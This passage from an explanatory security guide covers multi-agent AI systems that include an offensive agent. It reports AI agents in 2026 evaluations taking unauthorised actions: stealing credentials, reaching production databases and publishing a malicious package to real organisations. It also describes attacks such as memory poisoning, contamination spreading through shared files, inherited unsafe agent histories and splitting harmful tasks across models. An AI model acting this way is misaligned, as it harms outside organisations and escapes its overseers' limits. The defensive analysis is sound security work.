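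Agents often compress old notes into general lessons as part of routine maintenance. Lin and colleagues point out that this may give a poisoned note more priority and apparent authority. They also cite a study in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. At the booking company, the note "this flaw may be a false alarm" could become "ignore flaws of this type" without anyone attacking the findings store.

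### Into shared files

Private memories do not stop contamination from spreading if the agents exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this in simulated offices and households where each person had a separate AI assistant. The assistants could not message each other or read each other's memories. They could only read and write documents that their users shared during ordinary work.

The researchers ran 36 simulations twice with each of four models, putting an attack into one document in each simulation. An assistant that read the document might store the attacker's goal in its memory and later write it into a new document for someone else. On average, the goal reached 38% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

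In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents, contamination reached 60–80% of the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants and at least 90% of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro ones. Some chains passed through eight assistants in a row.

A few widely read documents and assistants caused most of the spread. Just over half of the contaminated assistants passed the goal to nobody, while the fifth that spread it most caused 69% of transmissions. One document was still contaminating new readers 41 time steps after it contaminated its first. The researchers argue that resetting an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, because the assistant could read another contaminated file the next day.

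A determined attacker with considerable help achieved these rates. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, and GPT-5.6 Luna alone took 4,002 development runs. The main version also depended on an internet service run by the attacker. Contaminated assistants sent it their new documents, and it put a clean copy of the attack back into each one. When the assistants had to reproduce the attack text from memory instead, it deteriorated at each step.

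The booking company's attacker agent could not contact such a service from a sandbox with no internet access. The company's repair and deployment agents might be able to, since they need outside packages and build tools. The company would have to restrict their connections too, or a report could get through the sandbox and start spreading from a less protected agent.

### When spread sustains itself

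Whether contamination dies out or grows depends on how many sessions read it and how often they adopt it. Suppose each contaminated session writes a note that three later sessions read, and each reader adopts the content with probability 0.2. The average number of new cases per existing case is:

3 × 0.2 = 0.6

If each case causes an average of 0.6 new cases, 100 cases would lead to about 60, then 36, then 22. A single case would produce an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 cases in total, counting itself. If ten sessions read each note, each case instead causes an average of 10 × 0.2 = 2 new cases. The number of new cases then doubles at each step until no new readers remain or somebody intervenes.

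Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use the same reasoning to explain how one agent's bad decision might spread to many others, as may have happened on the message board used by the Hugging Face attackers. In their simplest model:

R₀ = *d* × *q*

Here *d* is the average number of handoffs an affected session makes before it recovers or somebody isolates it, and *q* is the probability that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour. An outbreak tends to die out if R₀ is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. The company can lower *d* by giving each note fewer readers or isolating affected sessions sooner. It can lower *q* by making agents better at rejecting bad instructions.

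Wu and colleagues did not measure R₀ in a working system. *Share-Borne AI Virus* estimates a similar figure from its larger simulations, where each assistant contaminated early passed the goal to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. The figure later fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out.

The booking company can be below the threshold and still be at risk. For a system with several kinds of agent, Wu and colleagues calculate R₀ from a matrix of which kinds pass work to which others. If work moves only from attacker to triage to repair to deployment and never returns, the calculated R₀ is zero, because contamination can't spread past the last agent. But it could still reach the agent that holds the release key, and one harmful release may do all the damage an outsider wants.

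A shared findings store can also carry contamination back to the attacker agent, which may read the store to avoid reporting old flaws. Each new triage session may read it for advice, so a company with only four agents could have hundreds of sessions exposed to the same contaminated note.

### Taking over unfinished work

Wu and colleagues measured how agents respond to unsafe work that another agent has started. They built 20 scenarios, such as releasing software or handling medical messages, and compared three conditions. The agent received either a legitimate task, a direct request for a harmful action, or the history of another agent that was about to take that action. In the last condition, the only new instruction was to continue. The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

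| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

An agent that behaves safely by itself may therefore be much less reliable when it takes over from another. Each model attempted each scenario only once per condition, so the percentages are rough. Even a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The researchers also produced the unsafe histories with a model whose refusals had been weakened, and tested only one handoff at a time.

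The content of the history mattered more than its length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never carried out the harmful action when given a quarter, half or three-quarters of the history, but did so 85% of the time when given the complete history, which ended in a fully written command. With the shorter histories, it mostly stalled or ran out of time, so the lack of harmful actions doesn't mean they made it behave well.

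This experiment is a strong reason for the booking company not to let the repair agent resume the attacker agent's session, even though that session already contains all the background. The repair agent should start a new session with its own task and a confirmed finding, and should never inherit a command that the attacker agent has written but not yet run.

### Labels that travel with the data

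Information-flow control is a more systematic defence. Software attaches a provenance label to each piece of data and updates the label when a program combines that data with other data. The result usually gets the trust level of its least trusted input.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied this idea to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, FIDES, uses labels to track how far each piece of data can be trusted and who may see it. Like CaMeL, it checks these labels against fixed rules before the agent uses a tool.

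At the booking company, the attacker agent's report is untrusted, so everything the repair agent writes after reading it becomes untrusted too, including the patch. A strict rule would then stop the deployment agent from releasing the patch.

Like CaMeL, FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text from the planner. But the repair agent cannot fix a flaw without learning something about it, so the company needs an explicit rule for when untrusted data may become trusted. It could treat a finding as confirmed after the tester reproduces it, and a patch as ready for release after it passes independent tests and a person approves it. The labels ensure that nothing skips those checks, but an unsafe patch may still pass if the checks are weak.

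Labels also disappear easily at a handoff. If the orchestrator summarises a labelled report in an ordinary message, the words arrive without the label, much as they did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' recruitment system. A database with no field for labels can lose them too. The findings store should therefore record the source of every entry, prevent agents from editing that record, and give each summary the lowest trust level of anything that went into it.

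A label that names only the last sender can make matters worse by adding to the undue trust in subagents that Anthropic warned about. If the triage agent repeats a claim from a hostile library, the label "triage agent" is accurate but hides where the claim began, so the label must identify the library too. Wu and colleagues likewise point out that confirming who sent a message is not enough, since a recognised sender may itself be contaminated.

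### Separate memories, expiry and rollback

Even with reliable labels, an agent may act on text it should have treated with suspicion, so limiting what it can read is safer. The booking company could split its findings store in two. The attacker agent would write to an inbox that only the tester reads, and the tester would copy confirmed findings, without notes, into the store that the other agents use. If the attacker agent needs to know which flaws are old, the company could send it a list of file and line numbers.

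The company also has to look for connections that nobody planned. Wu and colleagues examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found that separate containers could sometimes still communicate. Two containers started by one popular coding tool joined the same default network, and a program in one could read a file offered by the other. A tool that gave each test its own network blocked the same attempt. The company could repeat this check by placing a random code in one test and trying to read it from another.

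A filter can examine new memories before an agent saves them. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier looked for instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It caught every contaminated memory from the main attack but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. An attacker who knew about the filter could try wording the text to get past it.

Expiry dates limit how long a bad memory can last, if agents cannot extend them. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which later memory updates refresh the harmful content. They also note that systems that keep the most frequently used memories may preserve a poisoned entry and discard legitimate ones. An entry in the findings store should therefore expire a fixed time after its original source arrived, even if an agent has since copied or summarised it.

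Rolling the memory back to an earlier state requires the company to know when the contamination began, and it also removes legitimate findings added since then. Deleting only the bad entry can preserve more of the memory but may miss what agents have derived from that entry. In one study that Lin and colleagues cite, an agent learned new skills from harmful old ones. Removing the original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

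The booking company would need to trace a bad finding to every summary, code branch and document that used it. Provenance labels make this much easier, but only if the company kept them from the start. Rollback also cannot undo harm that a release has already done, such as sending guests' details to an outsider.

### What the defences cost in cooperation

Defences can also make agents worse at working together. Peigné and colleagues measured this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), using a simulated team in which an attacker corrupted one agent and harmful instructions spread to the others. Giving the agents general safety instructions, or false memories of having handled such attacks safely, reduced the spread but tended to make them less willing or able to collaborate on legitimate work.

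AgentCanary reports the same trade-off with a single agent. A security add-on called Shield reduced GLM-5's unsafe outcomes from 9.4% to 5.0% in one set of hidden-instruction tests, but task completion fell from 96.1% to 85.1%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the prevented actions would have been and whether someone can finish the lost tasks another way.

A general warning to distrust other agents would be a poor choice for the booking company, because the repair agent might reject genuine findings along with false ones. Fixed fields and an independent tester target the suspicious content more precisely, but some flaws will not fit the fields. For those, a person could read the attacker agent's full explanation and write a new description for the repair agent. This would be slow, but it should be rare if the company chooses its fields well.

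## Whether agents that are safe alone stay safe together

An attacker agent can influence systems it cannot reach, even if its reports are accurate and contain no hidden instructions, because other agents act on its findings.

### Calculating effective authority

To see how far this influence extends, the company can draw its agents as points, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can cause the second to act. An agent's effective authority is its own authority plus that of every agent it can reach along the arrows. If A(*x*) is the authority of agent *x*, and R(*x*) is the set containing *x* and every agent it can reach, then:

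E(*x*) = the union of A(*y*) for all *y* in R(*x*)

Suppose the attacker's findings go to triage, triage triggers repair, and repair triggers deployment, with no person involved.

| Agent | Own authority | Agents it can cause to act | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Release to production | None | Release to production |
| Repair | Write to a separate branch | Deployment | Write to the branch, release to production |
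| Triage | Read source code and the list of company systems | Repair, deployment | Read code and the list, write to the branch, release to production |
| Attacker | Use test accounts on the staging copy | Triage, repair, deployment | All of the above, plus the test accounts |

The attacker agent has the least direct access to the company's real systems but the widest effective authority.

The table assumes that the orchestrator is an ordinary program that passes findings along in a fixed order. If it is instead a language model that reads the report and decides what to do next, the company has to add an arrow to the orchestrator. The attacker agent's effective authority then includes starting any agent and issuing its credentials. The findings store can also add arrows. If every agent acts on what it reads there, any agent that can write to the store can cause any other to act, so all agents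 with write access have the same effective authority.

This calculation gives an upper limit. The attacker agent can cause the deployment agent to release something, but it may not be able to choose what, because the repair agent writes the patch.

### What a gate removes and what it narrows

The company could add a policy gate that blocks deployment until the new version passes tests and a person approves it. No agent could then cause a release by itself. If a test failed or the person refused, the old version would stay in production.

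The gate doesn't remove the earlier arrows, because the attacker agent can still cause the triage agent to read source code and the repair agent to change the branch. The tests also add a new arrow, because they have to run the new code before anyone approves it. If the test machine holds a password, the attacker agent's effective authority includes everything that password gives access to.

The gate narrows the attacker agent's influence over releases but does not remove it. A harmful patch can still get through if the tests do not check for the harm and the person does not notice it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that an approval screen may show one agent's general aim but omit the actions other agents will take as a result. For example, a screen labelled "Fix invoice permissions" might not show that the release also changes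 a database. Nguyen and colleagues compiled their list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it, but did not measure how often approval screens omit such actions. The company can reduce the risk with little effort by listing on the screen every action the approval will trigger.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did,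 so it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred permission tokens, which both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. A user who wanted debugging information would have to supply a token for the destination file, so a user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler write there.

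The booking company's repair agent is in a position similar to the compiler's. It can change any file on its branch, and it relies on the attacker agent's report to decide which one. A false report could lead it to change the file that controls administrator accounts. The company cannot copy Hardy's remedy exactly, because the attacker agent has no write access to pass on and should not have any. Instead, the separate tester that replays the exploit could issue tokens for only the files the exploit passed through. Some repairs would involve other files, so the repair agent would need a way to request access to them.

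In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They related this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence something trusted, so tracking where a request came from is another possible defence.

### Rules that cover the whole path

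*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which does this through mandatory access control, in which the operator sets rules that the agents cannot change.

In one example, a household installs a web browser agent from an outside supplier. When the user searches for something, the browser agent asks the smart lock agent to open the front door. The browser agent has no tool for opening doors, but the lock agent does, and it opens the door as asked.

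SEAgent records messages and tool calls as arrows in a graph. Here the path runs from the browser agent to the lock agent to the unlocking tool. The operator has labelled the browser agent as unverified and the tool as highly sensitive. One rule forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents are in between, so SEAgent blocks the unlocking call. Other rules can leave the decision to the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent permits the action.

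Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two public collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. No attack succeeded against SEAgent, while 39% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. They chose rules and labels for these kinds of attack, so the result shows what SEAgent can do when an operator has set it up well. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none that used one or two tools and two (5.13%) of those that used three or more. Both blocked tasks involved information from Wikipedia.

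Checking the rules took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average. On short tasks, SEAgent's memory component increased token use by about a third, and the share of correct tool calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. In longer simulations with several agents, SEAgent used 32–39% fewer tokens than the comparison system.

Those multi-agent simulations ran without the security rules, so they do not show how often SEAgent would block legitimate cooperation. The smart lock attack was only a case study. Ji and colleagues also assume agents exceed their permissions only when hostile text from outside prompts them. But the rule against unverified agents depends on the path, whatever the agent's motive, so it could also stop an attacker agent that misbehaved on its own.

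The booking company could label its attacker agent as unverified and its release tool as sensitive. As with FIDES, though, it would need a narrow exception for patches that had passed the gate. SEAgent's prompt to the user includes an option to allow the same pattern permanently, so one careless click could reopen the path from the attacker agent to the release tool.

The findings store creates another problem because SEAgent clears its graph after each round of work. Retrieving an entry from SEAgent's own memory restores the old connections, but retrieving one from a separate database might not. The store would have to supply each finding's original source, or the path might appear to begin at the store.

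### Results that need two agents

Simple arrows also miss results that require two things at once. For example, breaking into the booking company's production system takes a working exploit and a network route to production. The attacker agent has the exploit and the deployment agent has the route, so neither could break in alone, and checking them separately would not reveal the danger.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden result and still reach it together. The proof needs only one rule, in which *u*₁ is the exploit, *u*₂ is the route and *f* is the break-in:

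{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*

An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ cannot reach *f*, but two agents that have one each can reach it together. An ordinary arrow from *u*₁ to *f* would wrongly imply that the exploit was enough by itself.

Spera's method checks a group of agents by starting with everything they have between them. It adds any result whose requirements are all present, and repeats this until there is nothing new to add. If the forbidden result appears, the group is unsafe. The company could describe its gate the same way, with a release requiring a patch, passing tests and approval.

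Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once, so such steps are common, but the figure does not measure how many are dangerous. Spera's method, on which the paper discloses a provisional patent, is useful for checking known combinations. The method cannot find combinations that nobody has listed, which is a limitation here because an offensive agent's job is to discover new ones.

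### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a study by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues for a 2026 AAAI symposium, tested whether an orchestrator would create such combinations by itself. The study used 14 simulated business scenarios in finance, security and human resources. In each, a user made one ordinary-sounding request and the orchestrator divided it into three subtasks.

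One request was for live customer account data that board members could view on their own devices. The orchestrator planned to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each step looked routine, but together they would have exposed personal data without the agreement that company policy required.

The researchers counted 10 of the 14 plans (71%) as confirmed attacks. According to their abstract, every subtask passed six families of classifier, programs that flag harmful text, but the detailed results are less clear-cut. Four of the classifiers flagged none of the 42 subtasks, including the only two that could block one. A fifth flagged 16, but also flagged 7 of 24 harmless subtasks. The sixth read whole plans and flagged 11 of the 14 attack plans and all eight harmless ones.

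Ahad and colleagues then tested a check on the whole plan. A language model read all the subtasks together and had to cite the policy clause they would break, while fixed rules checked for dangerous data flows, such as private records going to an outside address. Together, the two methods caught all 10 confirmed attacks and flagged none of the eight harmless plans. The researchers call checking the plan before any agent starts "both necessary and sufficient" to close the gap.

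The experiment does not establish that it is sufficient. A plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the plan-reading model called it unsafe, which meant the model could not miss a confirmed attack. The model was uncertain about the other four plans, which another model had rated as likely policy violations. If all four were real violations, the plan-reading model caught 10 of 14, and the fixed rules would raise the total to 13. Zero false alarms in eight plans is also consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 31%.

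The study also does not show that a plan-level check is necessary. When the researchers asked another model to look for violations in single steps, it found a violation in each of the 14 plans, so a better reviewer of individual subtasks might have stopped some of them. The researchers argue that CaMeL and FIDES act too late, but did not run either system on these plans. A rule like SEAgent's ban on emailing sensitive personal data might have stopped the customer records at the publishing step.

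The scenario closest to a mixed-role system went from scanning a network to matching known flaws and writing exploits. The 71% figure excludes it because the researchers wrote that request themselves, whereas a model wrote the 14 requests they counted. The study is good evidence that checking steps separately can miss a harmful plan, but weak evidence of how often this would happen at a company like the booking company.

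### Combining a restrained model with an unrestrained one

An earlier result shows that the same problem can arise between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that rarely refuses. The strong model did difficult work that looked harmless, and the weaker model used the results for the harmful part, so the strong model never had to produce anything harmful.

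In one task, Jones and colleagues asked models to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Other pairs gained less. For example, Mixtral 8x7B succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. The exact rates are uncertain because a model wrote the questions and GPT-4 judged the answers, but these weaknesses probably do not explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

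*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with newer models. On 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it usually refused. When a weak model divided each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's answers, the rate rose to 45–51%. A fairer baseline than the 1.3% is the weak model's score on its own, which was little better than guessing. The combination helped less with models that seldom refused direct questions.

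The effect can also outlast the conversation. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on safeguarded models' harmless answers, which closed about 40% of the capability gap to an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field. Unrestrained partners are also easy to obtain. Anyone can download open-weight models, and their safeguards are much easier to remove, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

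A mixed-role system may contain such a pair by design. If the booking company gives its repair agent a strong, heavily safeguarded model and its attacker agent a weaker, less restrained one, the attacker agent could get the repair agent's help with an exploit by presenting part of it as an ordinary coding problem. The attacker agent has less to gain if it already has the stronger model. Either way, the company can prevent this by not letting the repair agent answer the attacker agent's questions.

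Brown and colleagues recommend monitoring a user's requests over time. At the booking company, such a monitor would need to follow the task across all the agents, because each agent's log might show only harmless requests.

### Reviewing a plan that can change

Plan-level review might solve all of these problems for the booking company's repairs and releases, because a reviewer who sees every agent's part can notice a harmful combination before it happens. As with CaMeL, the argument is less convincing for the attacker agent, which cannot plan its attempts in advance.

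The effect of a fixed plan can still depend on the data it uses. In a test by Ji and colleagues, an assistant protected by CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave the wrong person access to a house because a message contained a false ID. Reviewing the plan alone would not have revealed the problem.

There is also a theoretical limit on predicting whether an agent will cause harm. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will cause harm requires knowing whether the first program will ever finish, which no general method can determine for every program. If the agent has limited memory and time, the question can always be answered in principle, but answering it may take an impractical amount of computation.

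The proof rules out a perfect reviewer for every possible agent. The company can still allow only simple plans that it can check, or refuse any plan it does not understand, but it will sometimes refuse a harmless one.

The company could also review the work as it happens, but the reviewer may recognise the harm too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an agent working through a divided task often does damage, such as accessing credentials, several steps before it completes the harmful goal. The reviewer therefore needs to stop dangerous steps even when the final aim is still unclear.

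One-use approvals like those in Jing's system would stop an agent from changing a patch or its destination after a person had approved them. The company has to contain the attacker agent mainly by keeping it in the sandbox during the test and reviewing each finding as it leaves the sandbox.

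## Who is responsible when an offensive agent causes harm

If the sandbox or the review of findings fails and someone is harmed, an investigator will want to know which agent and which step caused the harm. Managers will ask who in the organisation was responsible for preventing it, and a court may have to decide who is legally liable.

Several parties can be responsible for the same harm in different ways. The attacker agent may have made the first mistake, an engineer may have had the job of stopping that mistake from spreading, and the engineer's employer may have to pay for the damage. An agent can't pay damages or change how a company is run, so identifying it as the source of the mistake helps investigators explain what happened but doesn't settle who should have contained the mistake or who must pay.

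### What the logs must record

Investigators often can't repeat the incident to see what went wrong. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a government workshop in May 2026 heard that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so the logs from the original incident have to contain enough detail to explain it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* lists evidence that a company should keep about each agent. The table applies most of that list to the repair of the booking company's invoice flaw. It also adds a record of delegation, because one agent's work in that repair starts another's.

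| Record | What it shows | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent acted, with which credential, and who owns it | Repair agent, branch credential, owned by the head of development |
| Delegation | Who or what started the task | Orchestrator, after the triage agent confirmed finding 57 |
| Permission | The rules in force and the gate's decision | Version 9 of the rules, change to the invoice file allowed |
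| Approval | Who approved the action and what they saw | Release manager, with the time, the patch's digest and a copy of the screen |
| Data source | What the agent read first and where it came from | Finding 57, from the attacker agent, which had read an open-source library |

Each agent needs its own identity. If all four agents used the same service account, the identity entry would show only that one of them had acted. The logs should also include actions the gate blocked, as SC Media recommends, because a series of refused requests can show that an agent was looking for a way around its limits.

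The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a security executive, advises companies to treat an agent's account of its actions as an unverified claim and to rely on logs from the system that received the action. At the booking company, those logs would come from the staging copy, the code repository and the production servers.

### Finding the agent and the step

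Even complete logs can be hard to interpret. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failure from the logs. The test used 184 records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts marked the responsible agent and step in each.

The experts looked for a decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the record of a run, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is decisive if:

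Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If a run contained several decisive errors, the researchers blamed the earliest.

GPT-4o then looked for the mistake in each record in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the mistake. The table averages the results over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

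| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The method that was best at finding the agent did worse than guessing when it had to find the step. The best accuracy for the step was 14.2%, only slightly better than chance, and accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest records. The work was also hard for the three experts, who spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers.

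These were ordinary failures, such as wrong answers to research questions, and nobody was trying to hide the cause. The models are now old, and later methods such as RAFFLES may do better. But a company should not discipline an employee or sue a supplier because a model picked out one line in a log. The methods were more useful for finding patterns. In one well-known system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, which could help the booking company decide which agent to fix first.

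Blaming the earliest decisive error also creates a bias against the attacker agent in a mixed-role system. Work begins with that agent, so its mistakes will usually come first. Suppose it reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the triage agent skips the replay and a person approves the patch without reading it. Correcting any of these mistakes would have prevented the harm, but the rule would assign the blame to the attacker agent. That may fairly describe where the failure began, but it doesn't show which control the company should have had in place.

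### Three test incidents with different causes

Three incidents from 2026 show how much responsibility depends on decisions made before an agent starts.

The UK's AI Security Institute chose to give its agents internet access in the 122 hacking runs that Schneier discusses, so no agent escaped from a sandbox to get online. The institute also turned off some safety filters to measure the models' full abilities. Diario TI reports that the institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs.

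The institute found no evidence of later damage and acknowledged that human monitoring was decisive in stopping the most dangerous actions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the institute's monitors noticed unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and that staff contained the incident within an hour. Because the institute chose to allow internet access, it was responsible for watching how the agents used it.

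Anthropic's evaluation was supposed to be offline. The company reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, according to News Anyway. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a production database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a software package designed to get a target to install it. TechRadar reports that 15 systems installed the package, including one at a security company.

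According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did. News Anyway attributes this to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. TechRadar describes it as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner, and reports that Anthropic mainly blamed failures in its test software and operations. The difference matters because Irregular could have misconfigured the environment alone, but a misunderstanding would also involve Anthropic.

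Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing the transcripts, and notified Irregular and the three organisations four days later. Two of the three organisations had not known that anyone had broken in. Victims can't investigate an attack they haven't noticed, so whoever runs the agent has to look for harm outside its own systems.

Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a flaw in another company's service during an evaluation. A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that this incident also came from a misconfiguration by Irregular. That explanation leaves open whether Meta should have checked the environment before using it. Sibenco notes that one of OpenAI's incidents arose in Irregular's environment too, and argues that a company that outsources a function remains responsible for governing it.

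That argument is convincing when the check is this simple. Before each run, Anthropic or Meta could have tried to open an outside web page from the test machine, which would have loaded only if the machine was online.

### What government guidance expects

Australia and the United States both published guidance after these incidents. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, released *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. It covers organisations that test AI agents' hacking abilities or prepare agents for cyber defence, especially if the agents have credentials, tools or network access, or run with reduced safeguards. Its main audience is the senior leaders who authorise such tests.

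Four actions stand out in it:

- Before the test, work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.
- Test the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test.
- Fix weaknesses, and apply the lessons of incidents and evaluations to later tests.

The directorate also warns leaders not to rely only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. A manager who merely told the attacker agent to stay within scope would not meet this standard.

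The guidance covers securing the test environment but not production. At the booking company, it would apply to the attacker agent and the staging copy but not to the deployment agent's releases. For those, the company could turn to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK helped to write. CyberScoop reports that it calls for a person to approve high-impact actions and for the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

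The US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's civilian cyber security agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The agencies use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. The details in the last four rows of the table come from the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

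| Stage | Practices | Examples of what they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, set criteria for incidents, and run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Secure monitors | Watch the model, its software, the host and the network, and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Keep blocked actions as well as completed ones, pause similar agents, and revoke credentials |
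| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from clean copies, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |

The agencies define an SI control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the means of human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor a hostile outsider directed it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

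According to a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed. If the attacker agent had broken into the payment provider on its own, the company would have had a control incident. If the agent had followed an instruction hidden in a library, the agencies would not treat the break-in as the primary cause of a control incident, though it would still be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction is between an agent that departs from its task and one that an outsider has hijacked, and the two need different repairs.

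The TechRadar commentary calls this a blind spot because the definition leaves out actions that an outsider caused by prompt injection. It also objects that the document addresses the organisations running agents and offers little to the outsiders they may harm. Its other objection is that the document's list of things to monitor omits identities and access tokens. The criticisms are reasonable, though the executive's company sells security services to potential victims.

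Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent doing research got around restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and that Services Australia did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later.

Neither document makes anyone legally liable. But a court deciding whether a company was careless may compare its conduct with published practice, and National Law Review expects these practices to become a benchmark. An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a simple version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A company should take a precaution if:

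B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is the reduction. Suppose replaying every finding costs the booking company €4,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a harmful release from 3% to 1%. If such a release would cost hotels and guests €500,000, the expected loss falls by 0.02 × €500,000, or €10,000. That is more than the replay costs, so the company would find it hard to justify skipping it. The formula is weak here because nobody has good figures for P.

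The division of work between companies is still unsettled. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

### Permission to attack a computer

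Penetration testers commit no crime when they break into a system with its owner's consent. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform a function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that access and no consent from someone who does. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access.

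Permission therefore has to come from whoever controls the target. The booking company can authorise an attack on its own staging copy but not on its payment provider, whatever instructions it gives the attacker agent. If a cloud company hosts the staging copy, its terms may also restrict testing.

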